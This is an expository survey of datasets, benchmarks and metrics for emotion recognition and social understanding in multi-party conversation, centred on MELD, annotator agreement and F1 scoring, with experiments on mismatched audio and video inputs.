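# Datasets and benchmarks for testing emotional and social competence in group conversation

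## Group conversation and how machines are tested on it

A multi-party conversation has three or more participants, such as a staff meeting, a family dinner, a seminar or a chat group. Researchers also call it group conversation or multi-party dialogue. Companies now use AI systems in these settings as note-takers, facilitators and chat assistants, and for more than twenty years researchers have been building recordings, transcripts and tests to measure how well machines handle group conversation. Some tests concern feelings, while others concern how involved people are or who is talking to whom. Most work on dialogue systems has dealt with conversations between one user and one machine, and Mahajan and Shaikh (2021), in *On the Need for Thoughtful Data Collection for Multi-Party Dialogue*, argue that methods built for two speakers do not simply generalise to more.

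Suppose four friends are using a shared chat to plan a leaving dinner for a fifth. Mara writes that the Lebanese place has a table at eight and adds, "Can you ring them?" Jonas writes, "Who's collecting for the present?" Priya writes, "I did it last time." Mara writes, "So is that a yes?" Tom reads every message but doesn't reply.

Speaker and addressee (the person an utterance is for) are easy to identify when only two people are talking. Traum (2022), in *Multiparty Dialogue Structure & Introduction to Multifloor Dialogue*, gives the two-party rules: if I am not the speaker, you are, and the addressee is whoever is not speaking. In a group of four, "you" could mean any of the other three. Obligations are also less clear in a group. A lone addressee has to answer a question, or at least looks rude for ignoring it. When a question goes to several people at once, Traum leaves open whether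 each of them owes an answer, whether an answer from any one of them is enough, or whether nobody has to answer.

A two-person chat has no one in Tom's position. Traum distinguishes the addressee from the side participant, who belongs to the conversation but whom the speaker is not addressing at that moment. Bystanders, whose presence the speakers tolerate, and eavesdroppers, whom they do not know about, are further removed from the conversation. Whether Tom is an addressee or a side participant depends on whether Mara meant to address him. His silence could mean agreement, boredom, annoyance at the price or a busy evening, and the transcript would be the same in each case.

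A group can also hold several conversations at once. The chat is about both a table and a present, and Priya's "I did it last time" turns down a different job depending on which she meant. *A Survey of Challenges and Methods* (Ganesh, Palmer and Kann, 2023) reports an analysis of spontaneous small-group talk in which an average of 1.79 conversations ran at once, with a maximum of four. Sessions with speakers aged 14 to 24 contained up to 70 separate conversations, each lasting about 44 seconds. But the survey also cites a study of three-person dialogue in which short runs of utterances mostly involved only two of the speakers. A system that treats a group chat as a series of private chats will therefore often be right, and its average score can hide how badly it does the rest of the time.

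Finally, the group has to work out who speaks next. In a two-person conversation the speakers alternate, but here any of the four could reply, and an AI assistant in the chat would have to decide whether to speak at all. It could offer to make the booking or ask Mara whom she meant, but it would probably do best to stay quiet, at least until Priya has answered.

### Reading a conversation and joining one

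Tests of group conversation target three abilities. A system may have to recognise people's states, such as whether Priya is annoyed (emotion) or Tom is still paying attention (engagement). It may have to follow the dialogue, for example by working out that Priya was probably answering Jonas. Or it may have to take part, which means choosing when to speak, whom to address and what is worth saying. *Multi-Party Conversational Agents* (Sapkota, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 70 papers, divides the field in much the same way, into "state of mind modeling", "semantic understanding" and "agent action modeling". The categories overlap. For instance, the survey classes the task of deciding whether an utterance is a question or a statement as state of mind modeling, though it could as easily count as following the dialogue.

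Recognising what is happening in a conversation and acting in it are different abilities, and the difference affects what a test score can show. Traum's *Computational Approaches to Dialogue* separates dialogue modelling, which takes an observer's view, from dialogue management, which takes a participant's view because it means deciding what to do next. A program that summarises meetings needs only the observer's view, but one that takes part needs both. Its actions also change what the others say next, whereas a finished transcript stays the same whatever the program does.

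*Towards Social AI* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveys only work on understanding, which it calls a fundamental prerequisite for socially intelligent agents. That seems right for Mara's chat, because an assistant that cannot tell that Priya is fed up will sooner or later ask her to collect the money. But it is too strong as a general rule. Traum's examples include Eliza, a 1966 program that built its replies by matching patterns in the user's words. It made minimal use of context and still kept up a conversation of sorts.

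There is stronger evidence that understanding a conversation is not enough for a model to behave well in it. In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a helpful message and asked where in a group chat it belonged. The models chose a moment that at least one participant considered ideal 57.8% of the time when they could see the whole transcript, but only 19.0% of the time when they had to decide live. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) tested 16 vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, over 200 trials each. Telling a model how deeply to reason about another agent's beliefs did not reliably change its behavior to match. That experiment relied on nonverbal signals, so it is less directly relevant to everyday group chat, but it also found a gap between reasoning and behavior.

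Sapkota and colleagues find that the best systems often exceed 80% on tasks the paper classes as agent action, such as choosing an addressee or a reply, while most other tasks average around 60%. But in reply selection, the system reads an existing conversation and picks the best reply from a list, with nobody waiting for the answer. This is closer to a recognition test than to joining a conversation, so the higher scores don't show that joining a conversation is easier than understanding it.

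### Corpora, benchmarks and splits

A corpus is a collection of recorded or written conversations, usually with labels added. Both the labels and the work of adding them are called annotation. Annotators read a set of guidelines, go through the conversation one utterance at a time (an utterance is one stretch of speech or one message by one participant), and choose each label from a fixed list. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. A corpus and a benchmark often share one name, which causes confusion. *M3-SLU* (2025) is a benchmark with no new recordings of its own. It takes roughly 8,000 stretches of more than a minute each from four existing corpora, including dinner-party recordings and business meetings, and adds questions that a model can answer only if it can tell the speakers apart.

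Researchers normally split labelled data into a training set, which a model learns from, and a test set, which it sees only when it is scored. Without this split, a model could do well by remembering the answers. For MUIR, the dataset in *GroupGPT* (2026), 30 volunteers extracted logs from nearly 50 of their own group chats, and the team randomly split 2,500 segments into 2,000 for training and 500 for testing. That is about fifty segments per chat. Unless the team also kept whole chats apart, the same friends and running jokes will appear in both sets, and the score will reflect how the model does with groups it has seen in training, not with new groups that an assistant might join.

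### Where the conversations come from

Mahajan and Shaikh's survey, the first devoted to corpora of group conversation, covers 343 papers and is limited to English. It divides corpora into spoken and written. Spoken corpora are either scripted or unscripted. Written ones are either synchronous, where people type to each other live, or asynchronous, like forum posts. This scheme still works, but it predates language models that can write a plausible group chat on demand, so a current list of sources also needs a category for synthetic conversations.

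Scripted television is the most convenient source. The sound is clean, the cast is large, and characters often show strong emotion. MELD, which takes its scenes from the sitcom *Friends*, is the best-known example; MEISD has 1,000 dialogues from ten series. However, the emotions are written for an audience to notice. Mahajan and Shaikh add that scripted talk lacks the hesitations and repetitions of ordinary speech, so a model trained on it has little exposure to them.

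Researchers control the room in staged laboratory meetings, and no other kind of source offers as much detail about what the silent people are doing. The AMI corpus holds 100 hours of meetings, most with four people acting out a scenario. It includes video, audio, pen movements and whiteboard content, with labels for gaze and gesture. *M3-SLU* describes AMI as "real business meeting recordings", but although the meetings took place, most of the business was invented. Sapkota and colleagues think researchers underuse the corpus because its subject, product design, is so narrow.

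The ICSI corpus contains 72 hours of recordings from 75 natural meetings, which would have happened anyway, with three to ten people in each. Such recordings are hard to find. Kamoi and colleagues (2026) complain in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* that the public ones are heavily skewed towards governmental meetings and debates, with few business meetings. This bias is a problem for studying turn-taking, because a debate usually has a chair who assigns the turns. Recording people secretly keeps their conversation natural, and one older corpus of London teenagers did this, but Mahajan and Shaikh now ask for informed consent from every participant.

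Chat and game logs provide the large datasets. Ganesh and colleagues describe one collection from the support channels of Ubuntu, a free operating system, with over 26 million messages and no annotations, and another with 70,000 messages in which annotators marked the threads by hand. The logs already include speaker names. Players of the board game Settlers of Catan have to bargain with each other in the chat, so their logs contain offers, refusals and alliances. Logs record only what people type. *LLMberjack* (2026) notes that nonverbal cues, the physical setting and overlapping turns heavily shape spoken group talk and are mostly missing online. Private chats, which would be closer to Mara's, rarely become public.

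Synthetic conversations fill the gap cheaply, with a language model writing the dialogue and often the test questions too. For *MP-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, a language model generates questions about a generated discussion. A text-only model then answers each question twice, once from the bare transcript and once with the speakers' names added. Only the questions it gets wrong without the names and right with them are kept. Each remaining question therefore depends on knowing who spoke, which is a stronger guarantee than most human-written tests can offer.

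The weakness of simulated conversations is in the dialogue itself. Kamoi and colleagues compared them with human conversations, looking for inconsistent and uncollaborative behaviour, and found substantial discrepancies. Jonas's reply to Mara, which ignores her question, is an example of such behaviour. *GroupMemBench* (2026), a test of memory over synthesised group chats, gives a second reason for caution. In that test, a simple keyword-ranking method, BM25, matched or beat most of the specialised memory systems. The paper attributes this to the systems discarding the thread structure when they store the chat. That may well be right, but generated chats may also repeat keywords more than human chats do, and only a comparison on human chats would settle it.

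Very few corpora of any kind include a machine among the speakers. Recent exceptions include *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026), in which a language model facilitates text chats among groups of three people.

### How far annotators agree

Labels come from people, who will disagree about whether "I did it last time" is angry, sad or neutral. Inter-annotator agreement measures how often they choose the same label. The raw percentage is a poor guide because some agreement happens by chance, and how much depends on the number of labels and how common each one is. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give an extreme case in which 95% of utterances are statements and 5% are requests for information. Two annotators who label at random in those proportions will agree about 90.5% of the time, so a real pair who reached 90% would be doing worse than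 chance.

Kappa corrects for this. Write A_o for the observed agreement and A_e for the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e)

Suppose two annotators label 100 utterances and agree on 60. Both use "neutral" for half the utterances and each of five emotions for a tenth. If they assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would agree on "neutral" 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the time and on each emotion 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the time, for a total of 0.30. Kappa is therefore (0.60 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.43, meaning the annotators achieved 43% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and a negative value is worse than chance. Computational linguists have often treated 0.67 as the threshold for usable labels, though Artstein and Poesio describe a long argument about which levels are acceptable.

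"Kappa" refers to more than one formula. Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each annotator uses each label, while Fleiss's version for several annotators pools everyone's labels. In Artstein and Poesio's worked example, the two methods give 0.348 and 0.341, so the choice rarely matters much, but it can move a borderline dataset over a threshold.

Annotators can have a high kappa and still be wrong because, as Artstein and Poesio point out, two observers may share the same prejudice. For example, if Priya is annoyed but both annotators label her message a joke, they agree on the wrong label.

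### Scoring a model against the labels

For a single label, say anger, precision is the share of the utterances the model called angry that the annotators also called angry. Recall is the share of the annotators' angry utterances that the model found. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only when both are high. A dataset with seven emotions therefore yields seven F1 scores, and there are two common ways to average them. Macro F1 takes the plain mean, so that each class counts the same. Weighted F1 multiplies each class's score by its share of the data, so that common classes dominate. (Engagement ratings often form a continuous curve instead of classes, and call for another measure, the concordance correlation coefficient.)

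The choice between weighted and macro F1 can decide whether a model looks good. If a test set has 90 neutral utterances and 10 angry ones, a model that always answers "neutral" gets an F1 of 0.95 for neutral and 0 for anger. Its weighted F1 is 0.85, but its macro F1 is 0.47. The rare label is often the one that matters in group conversation, and a reader who saw only the weighted score would not know that the model cannot detect anger.

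Both averages have been criticised. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, shows that weighted F1 can fall when a model makes one more correct prediction or rise when it makes one more error. Macro F1 also depends on how common the classes are, so it does not strictly treat them all alike. Opitz also found that researchers seldom give a convincing reason for the metric they choose. In addition, two different formulas are called macro F1. One averages the per-class F1 scores, as above. The other averages precision and recall over the classes and then combines the two averages. The results can differ by as much as 0.5. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, recommend averaging the per-class scores, because the alternative can give too high a score to a model that heavily favours a few labels. They ask researchers to at least state which formula they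 used.

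## Emotion: labelling each utterance in a group scene

Emotion recognition in conversation means giving each utterance in a dialogue an emotion label. The label needs a definition first, because the emotion a speaker feels can differ from the one she expresses and the ones others perceive. When Priya writes "I did it last time", she may feel resentful because two people never paid her back, but her short, flat message expresses something milder. Jonas may read it as a joke and Mara as a refusal.

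In the standard datasets, an utterance's label records the emotion that outside annotators perceived when they read or watched the scene afterwards. The annotators were not part of the conversation and don't know the group's history, and nobody asks the speakers what they felt. In datasets drawn from television, the labels record how a few viewers read an actor's performance. A high score on such data shows that a model agrees with the annotators, not that it can tell what speakers feel. Agreeing with observers may be all a meeting assistant needs, since colleagues also have to go by what they can see and hear.

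Sentiment labels are coarser than emotion labels, marking each utterance as positive, negative or neutral. *MELD* (Poria, Hazarika and colleagues, 2018) derives sentiment from emotion by counting anger, disgust, fear and sadness as negative and joy as positive. Surprise can be positive or negative, so annotators judged each surprised utterance separately. In the test set, they labelled 119 positive and 162 negative.

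A mood lasts longer than an emotion and need not be about anything in particular. Tom may be silent because he has had a bad week, regardless of what Mara writes. *SCoPE* (Kaplan and Wermter, 2026) lists mood, personality and personal habits among the hidden influences on a speaker's emotions. MELD has no label for mood, and a scene of about ten lines would rarely be long enough to judge it.

### Categories and scales

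Most group datasets label each utterance with a category, usually neutral or one of the six emotions that the psychologist Paul Ekman proposed as universal (joy, sadness, fear, anger, surprise and disgust). The alternative is to rate each utterance on continuous scales of valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to excited. Many researchers add dominance, from powerless to in control, to separate anger from fear, which are both unpleasant and high in arousal.

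Categories are easy to explain to annotators and to score, but they don't record how strong a feeling is. Priya would be labelled angry whether she was slightly put out or furious. Scales record that strength and can track a feeling as it grows. SEMAINE, a set of recorded conversations between one person and a real or simulated machine, includes ratings on four scales for every fifth of a second. But few people can say with confidence whether a message's valence should be 0.3 or 0.5.

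Researchers sometimes estimate valence, arousal and dominance from the words alone, which works badly for casual talk. Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, averaged the published ratings of the words in each transcript. A fifth of MELD's test utterances contained no rated word. Choosing the emotion with the closest typical ratings gave the right MELD label 18.8% of the time, compared with 73.3% on a corpus of sentences composed to express one emotion each.

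### From EmotionLines to MELD

MELD began as EmotionLines, a text-only dataset of dialogue from *Friends*. EmotionLines sampled 250 dialogues at random from each of four length bands, which together covered 5 to 24 utterances. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, labelled each utterance from the transcript, and the majority label was used. The label "non-neutral" was given to 2,772 utterances where the workers agreed there was some emotion but not on which one.

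Poria and colleagues wanted sound and pictures as well. They searched the subtitles of every episode for each line's start and end times. They required the times within a dialogue to increase and all its lines to come from one scene. This check showed that some EmotionLines dialogues joined separate scenes. In one, Joey and his agent Estelle make up after a quarrel in season six, but the next three lines come from a season five conversation about going out that night. The team removed such cases and then cut a clip for each remaining utterance.

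Three graduate students then relabelled every utterance using the clips. In EmotionLines, "This guy fell asleep!" has the label non-neutral, but the students labelled it as anger after seeing Chandler's expression and hearing his raised voice. The team dropped the non-neutral category and removed the utterances on which all three students chose different labels, along with the dialogues they came from (89 utterances in 11 dialogues).

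In the training set, the number of angry utterances rose from 524 to 1,109 and the number of sad ones from 351 to 683, while the number of neutral ones barely changed. Most of the new cases probably came from utterances previously labelled non-neutral. If so, the workers could usually tell from the text that a character was upset, but the students needed the clip to tell whether the character was angry or sad.

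The finished dataset has 1,433 dialogues and 13,708 utterances, of which 9,989 are for training, 1,109 for development (tuning a model before the final test) and 2,610 for testing. Every utterance comes as text, audio and video, with one of seven labels. The average utterance has eight words and lasts 3.6 seconds, and about 42% have fewer than five words. These short utterances are hard to label because words like "yeah" and "okay" can express almost any emotion.

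MELD's test dialogues have 2.6 speakers on average and eight at most, so many of them must have only one or two, even though MELD is known as a group dataset. A MELD score therefore combines results from group scenes and two-person conversations, and papers seldom report them separately.

### The corpora listed beside MELD

EmoryNLP also consists of *Friends* transcripts, without sound or video, but its seven labels are joyful, peaceful, powerful, scared, mad, sad and neutral. MELD has no equivalent of peaceful or powerful, and EmoryNLP has no label for surprise or disgust, so scores on the two datasets are not comparable. Testing a model trained on one dataset with the other would require retraining it or using a rather arbitrary mapping between the labels.

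MEISD, the collection from ten television series, allows more than one emotion per utterance and adds ratings of intensity. Multiple labels suit group talk, where someone can be pleased about the restaurant and annoyed about the money in the same sentence. MPDD uses scripts of Chinese television series, and each line has labels for emotion, the intended listener, and the relationship between speaker and listener. Of all these corpora, it comes closest to recording how a group differs from a pair. M3ED appears in many lists of group corpora, but its 990 dialogues, from Chinese television series, are between two people.

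The corpora IEMOCAP and DailyDialog appear in nearly every comparison with MELD, but neither contains group conversation. IEMOCAP contains recordings of ten actors performing scripted and improvised scenes in pairs, with labels that include frustration and excitement. DailyDialog is a set of written everyday conversations between two people, taken from websites for English learners. Both are reasonable tests of emotion recognition, but with only two people in each conversation, a model never has to work out whose remark upset whom. Results on IEMOCAP are useful here mainly as a contrast to MELD.

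### What a score on MELD is worth

MELD's annotators marked 1,256 of the 2,610 test utterances (48.1%) neutral, so a program that always answers "neutral" has an accuracy of 48%. For the neutral class, its precision is 0.481 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 2 × 0.481 × 1 / (0.481 + 1) = 0.65. Its F1 for each of the other six emotions is 0. Its weighted F1 is therefore 0.481 × 0.65 = 0.31, and its macro F1 is 0.65 / 7 = 0.09. Papers usually multiply F1 by 100, which makes these scores 31 and 9.

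The best early model was DialogueRNN, a neural network that keeps a running state for each speaker. Poria and colleagues measured it at 60.25 weighted F1 from text and audio, but only 11.68 for fear and 7.89 for disgust. Scores rose as researchers began to fine-tune larger pretrained models, training them further on MELD's examples. *CLEAR* (Zhu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) compiles the results of many such systems. M2FNet, which combines text, audio and video, reached 66.71 in 2022, and InstructERC, a fine-tuned language model, reached 69.15 in 2023. The highest weighted F1 in the comparison is 71.90, by DialogueLLM, another fine-tuned language model, published in 2025.

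CLEAR (May 2026) gives a vision-language model the utterance, up to ten earlier ones, four pictures of the speaker's face and a separate audio model's written description of the voice. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the vision-language model on MELD's labels. They then trained a classifier to predict the emotion from the model's internal state and further features of the utterance's words and sound, instead of having the model write it out. CLEAR's weighted F1 is lower than DialogueLLM's, but its macro F1 is the highest among the compared systems that have scores for every emotion. *A Mixture-of-Experts Model for Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (Dutta, Balaji and Ganapathy, February 2026) had reported a weighted F1 of 69.5 for MiSTER-E, which weighs separate predictions from text, from speech and from both.

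| System | Year | Weighted F1 | Macro F1 | F1 on fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "neutral" | – | 31.3 | 9.3 | 0 |
| DialogueRNN | 2018 | 60.25 | 40.3 | 11.68 |
| M2FNet | 2022 | 66.71 | 47.88 | 3.45 |
| InstructERC | 2023 | 69.15 | not given | not given |
| DialogueLLM | 2025 | 71.90 | not given | not given |
| MiSTER-E | February 2026 | 69.5 | 56.4 | 30.6 |
| CLEAR | May 2026 | 70.07 | 57.46 | 39.61 |

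General-purpose commercial models do worse than the fine-tuned systems. In October 2026 Jing and Laban reported that two OpenAI models, gpt-audio-1.5 and GPT-5.2, chose the right label for about 60% of utterances when given only the words of that utterance. The macro F1 of gpt-audio-1.5 was 48 or 49, depending on the prompt. The best models of late 2026 would probably do better, because stronger models were already on sale by then and neither tested model received the earlier lines of the scene.

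Zhu et al. trained a classifier on the internal states of their vision-language model before and after fine-tuning. Accuracy rose from 59.99% to 69.75%. Fine-tuning may have improved the model's grasp of emotion, but part of the gain may come from learning the annotators' habits. The thousands of training examples reflect where three graduate students drew the line between neutral and mildly annoyed, and a new group of colleagues would draw it somewhere else.

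### Why progress looks flat

Weighted F1 on MELD rose by about nine points between 2018 and 2023 and has hardly changed since. The eight earlier systems in Kaplan and Wermter's comparison, which date from 2023 to 2025, scored between 61.77 and 69.00, and both the highest and second-lowest scores are from 2025. This plateau is surprising because language models improved so much over the same years, and their training data probably includes the scripts of *Friends*, which should help them.

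One reason is that the test set is too small to rank systems this close together. With 2,610 utterances and an accuracy of 70%, the margin of error is about ±1.8 points, and wider if utterances in the same scene tend to resemble each other. DialogueLLM's accuracy of 71.96% is higher than CLEAR's 70.43% by only about 40 utterances. Most of the ranking among systems from 2023 onwards could be due to chance.

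Weighted F1 also understates progress. Fear has 50 test utterances, or 1.9% of the total. F1 on fear rose from 3.45 with M2FNet to 39.61 with CLEAR, which adds 0.7 points to weighted F1 and 5.2 to macro F1. Between 2018 and 2026, macro F1 rose by 17 points and weighted F1 by 10. With only 50 examples, however, one more correct answer raises recall on fear by two points.

The labels also limit the scores. The graduate students agreed only moderately with one another (Fleiss's kappa of 0.43), so many test labels must be two-to-one votes. A model loses the point if it chooses the outvoted student's label, even when that label is reasonable. Nobody knows the exact maximum score, but it is well below 100.

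Better base models have not always raised scores. On EmoryNLP, Dutta and colleagues replaced the language model inside InstructERC with a newer and slightly larger one, and the score went down. Their own text-only system beat the original InstructERC by 0.2 points. In Kaplan and Wermter's results on MELD, a large share of the errors are still emotional utterances labelled neutral. Neutral is the safe guess when half the data is neutral, and it will remain so for any system trained mainly to raise weighted F1.

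### How much the earlier conversation helps

Emotion in a group should depend on what came before. "I did it last time" is hard to interpret without Jonas's question about the present. Jeong and Nyamathi (2026), in *Causal Emotion Recognition in Conversation*, measured how much history a model needs. They used a language model, without further training, to convert each utterance to numbers, and added a small network that read a chosen number of earlier turns and no later ones. They repeated each experiment with ten random starting points.

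On IEMOCAP with four emotions, weighted F1 rose from 64.94 with no earlier turns to 79.44 with ten and 80.56 with thirty, then levelled off. The score for sadness rose most, by about 22 points, and the score for anger least, by about 8. Jeong and Nyamathi suggest that angry people tend to use angry words, while a sad person may say only "I guess".

On MELD, adding earlier turns did not improve the overall score. The main version scored 59.22 with no earlier turns, 58.90 with five and 59.07 with ten. A version that processed each utterance sentence by sentence scored higher overall, but fell from 61.48 with no earlier turns to 61.02 with five and 60.91 with ten. In that version, only anger was an exception, gaining 2.8 points with ten turns. In *From Generative to Discriminative*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with a different kind of model. Adding the previous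 utterance to the words and sound of the current one raised their best system's macro F1 only from 48.59 to 48.77.

In contrast, Zhu and colleagues found that removing the dialogue history from CLEAR's vision-language model lowered macro F1 on MELD by 5.94 points, more than removing any other input. But they had fine-tuned the model with history and did not retrain it without, so part of the drop may come from giving the model a kind of input it wasn't trained on. Even so, a drop of that size in a model that can relate one line to another in detail suggests that the history contains information that Jeong and Nyamathi's simpler network could not extract. The claim that context stops helping almost at once holds for small add-on networks but is doubtful for large fine-tuned models.

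MELD is poorly suited to settling the question anyway. Its dialogues average fewer than ten utterances, so a model labelling the fifth line of a scene has only four earlier lines as context, and much of the story lies in other scenes. Its characters also change emotion quickly. Poria and colleagues counted 1,003 cases in the test set where a speaker's label differed from that speaker's previous one, which is about half of the times a character speaks again, judging by the average number of speakers. Of these changes, DialogueRNN detected 66%, but it both detected and correctly labelled only 36.7%.

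Kaplan and Wermter built a system around the idea that emotions persist. One part predicts a speaker's next emotion from the history, and another reduces the history's influence when it estimates that the emotion is changing. On MELD, these additions raised the underlying model's weighted F1 from 63.38 to 65.65, averaged over ten runs. The best setting gave history less weight on MELD than on IEMOCAP, which fits a comedy where a punchline can change the mood. A project meeting whose mood worsens over an hour would be a fairer test of whether a system can follow a group's feelings, but MELD contains nothing like it.

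### Words, voices and faces

MELD's annotators needed the clips, but models that use only the words beat models that use only the voice on this dataset. In 2018, Poria and colleagues reported that DialogueRNN scored 57.03 weighted F1 from text and 41.79 from audio. Eight years later, Dutta and colleagues compared fine-tuned language models and speech models on single utterances. The best text model scored 67.1 on MELD and the best speech model 54.9. On IEMOCAP the order was reversed, with 55.3 for text and 59.7 for speech.

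Watawana and colleagues found the same pattern in September 2026 with models that had not been fine-tuned on either dataset. On MELD, Gemma3-27b scored 47.32 macro F1 from the transcript, and the strongest speech model, Qwen3-Omni-30B, scored 43.33. On IEMOCAP, Gemma scored 54.16 and the best speech model 76.69. They conclude that most of the emotional signal in MELD is in the words. Sitcom writers do put a lot of emotion into the lines, but the same paper contains evidence for a less flattering explanation.

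MELD's clips are timed from subtitles and often badly cut, so many do not match their text. When Watawana and colleagues ran a speech recogniser over the audio, its word error rate (wrong, missing or extra words as a share of the true transcript) was 32.38%, against 8.06% on IEMOCAP. Some clips were so short that the recogniser returned nothing, though the line in the transcript was much longer. A text model therefore gets the complete sentence, while a speech model may get a fragment of it or part of somebody else's. This explains some of the advantage of text on MELD.

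Nearly every published MELD result uses the official transcripts, but a live system would have to make its own. Watawana and colleagues reached 66.04% accuracy at best with the official transcripts and 54.81% with automatic ones, which is not far above the 48% a system would get by always answering "neutral". An office recording may be easier to transcribe than MELD's clips, because it hasn't been cut into clips, or harder, because people talk over each other. Either way, a score based on the official transcripts is little help in predicting how well a product would do on that recording.

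Faces help a little, but in a group scene the system must first find the speaker's face among several, a problem that hardly exists with two people. Poria and colleagues left video out of their first models for this reason. Zhu and colleagues used a program that detects who is speaking. When they removed the pictures, CLEAR's macro F1 fell by 1.8 points, and removing the written description of the voice lowered it by 0.8 points.

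### Mismatched audio and video

The small gains might mean that models ignore voices and faces. In *When Audio and Video Mislead* (November 2026), Kim, Kim and colleagues tested this with three open models that accept text, sound and video: Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Baichuan-Omni-1.5 and MiniCPM-o 2.6. None had extra training for the task. The models labelled MELD's whole test set and 7,380 utterances from IEMOCAP. They always received the correct transcript and up to ten earlier utterances as text. In one condition they received nothing else. In the others they also received the correct audio, the correct video or both, or a version in which the audio, the video or both came from a different dialogue in the same dataset. Kim and colleagues chose the replacements without regard to their emotion labels, and repeated the main comparison with three different sets of pairings.

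Accuracy on MELD, in per cent, was as follows.

| Input besides the text | Qwen | Baichuan | MiniCPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.88 | 36.63 | 43.10 |
| Correct audio | 63.22 | 40.73 | 43.41 |
| Correct video | 61.00 | 36.90 | 41.88 |
| Correct audio and video | 62.84 | 36.63 | 44.48 |
| Wrong audio, correct video | 59.00 | 34.71 | 43.30 |
| Correct audio, wrong video | 62.34 | 33.14 | 44.56 |
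| Wrong audio and video | 58.16 | 32.95 | 41.61 |

Baichuan and MiniCPM are less accurate in every condition than a program that always answers "neutral". Their weighted F1 beats that program's 31.3 in every condition except one (Baichuan with correct audio and the wrong video), so they detect some emotion. But they also often report emotion where MELD's annotators did not.

Correct audio raised accuracy for all three models on both datasets, but on MELD only Baichuan's gain of about four points was larger than chance would explain. Correct video helped in two of the six model-dataset pairs and hurt in the other four. On MELD, Qwen scored one point higher with both audio and video than with neither, which could also be chance.

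The recordings still affected the models' answers. Replacing both audio and video with someone else's changed 18.78% of Qwen's answers on MELD and 41.80% of Baichuan's. Accuracy was lower than with the correct recordings in all 18 comparisons (three models, two datasets and three sets of pairings). In most cases it was also lower than with text alone, by about 3.7 points each for Qwen and Baichuan on MELD. The exception was MiniCPM on IEMOCAP, which scored slightly better with the wrong recordings than with text alone, but that result weakened when Kim and colleagues counted failed outputs as errors.

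Kim and colleagues also examined Qwen's internal processing in 106 cases where wrong audio had turned a right answer into a wrong one. They blocked the connections from the audio to the point where the model picks an emotion word. Blocking them in the last third of the network shifted the scores furthest towards the correct label, but restored the right answer in only ten cases. The audio has some influence in these late layers, but they are not the only source of the error.

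An important weakness of these experiments is that the replacement audio has its own words as well as its own tone, so a model may be confused because it has received two different sentences. Jing and Laban studied a milder conflict that occurs naturally, where the words of an utterance suggest one feeling and the speaker's voice another. They estimated the size of the conflict from the distance between the two on the valence, arousal and dominance scales. With gpt-audio-1.5 on MELD, an increase of one standard deviation in conflict raised the odds of an error by about 15% when the model received the audio. With audio, the model's overall accuracy fell from 59.7% to 58.0% with a simple prompt and from 60.6% to 54.0% with a more detailed one. But in almost a quarter of the utterances where words and voice disagreed, the audio corrected an answer that the model had got wrong from the transcript.

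All the MELD comparisons are affected by misaligned clips, in which the "correct" audio is sometimes a fragment of a neighbouring line. Even the matched condition therefore contains some mismatches, and the table probably understates the benefit of real voices. This kind of error is also likely in practice with group recordings. If a microphone picks up Jonas laughing while the transcript shows Priya's "I did it last time", a model that uses both may well label Priya's line as a joke.

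## Which emotion label counts as correct when people disagree

Nearly all the scores in the previous section depend on the assumption that each utterance has one correct emotion. Suppose the four friends meet to settle the dinner, and Jonas admits that he never collected the money for the present. Priya says, "Great." Jonas may take this as teasing, because she often teases him. Mara, who knows that two people never paid Priya back last time, may hear anger. Tom may hear only tiredness, and Priya might say she was disappointed. A benchmark has to give this utterance one label. If the label is anger, joy, neutral and sadness all count as errors, although each matches the view of someone in the room.

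MELD, the *Friends* dataset, labels the line "Great, now he is waving back" as disgust. The words suggest joy, but the speaker's flat tone and frown rule it out. They don't settle whether disgust is a better label than anger or annoyance, and different annotators could easily have chosen another.

### How votes become a label

*EmotionLines* (Chen, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) reports a Fleiss's kappa of 0.34 for the five crowd workers whose votes decided each *Friends* label, and the same value for the other half of the corpus, private Facebook Messenger chats between friends. The paper calls this a solid basis for a subjective task, but it is about half the 0.67 that computational linguists often ask for.

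The three students who labeled MELD had a kappa of 0.43, which gives a rough estimate of how often they were unanimous. If each student used the seven labels in about the same proportions as the test set, two students would agree by chance on about 29% of the utterances. A kappa of 0.43 then means that pairs of students agreed on about 60% of them (0.43 × 0.71 + 0.29). All three pairs agree in a unanimous vote, but only one pair agrees in a two-to-one vote. Since fewer than 1% of the utterances split three ways, a 60% agreement rate implies that about 40% of the labels were unanimous and about 60% were two-to-one votes. In that case, most of MELD's labels would have changed or been removed if one of the two students in the majority had chosen differently.

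Majority voting discards information about disagreement. The finished dataset doesn't distinguish lines on which all the annotators agreed from lines on which one disagreed. Voting also tends to remove the hardest lines. For example, Poria and colleagues dropped "You know? Forget it!" from MELD because it got one vote each for sadness, disgust and anger. (A line with the same words still appears in their sample of the finished data, labelled sadness.) The dataset in *Emotion and Intent Joint Understanding in Multimodal Conversation* (2024) leaves out a whole dialogue if annotators put one of its utterances in the category "other". An assistant in a live conversation can't skip difficult lines, so a test built this way is easier than real use.

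Agreement is lowest for EmoryNLP, the other *Friends* corpus. In *Emotion Detection on TV Show Transcripts with Sequence-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zahiri and Choi (2017) first had crowd workers choose from 37 emotions and got a kappa of 0.008, which is no better than chance. They cut the list to seven and reached 0.14. All four workers agreed on only 6% of the utterances. Another 24% had no most common label, because the workers split two against two or all chose differently. For these, Zahiri and Choi took as correct the label of the one worker whose other answers had come closest to the majority's.

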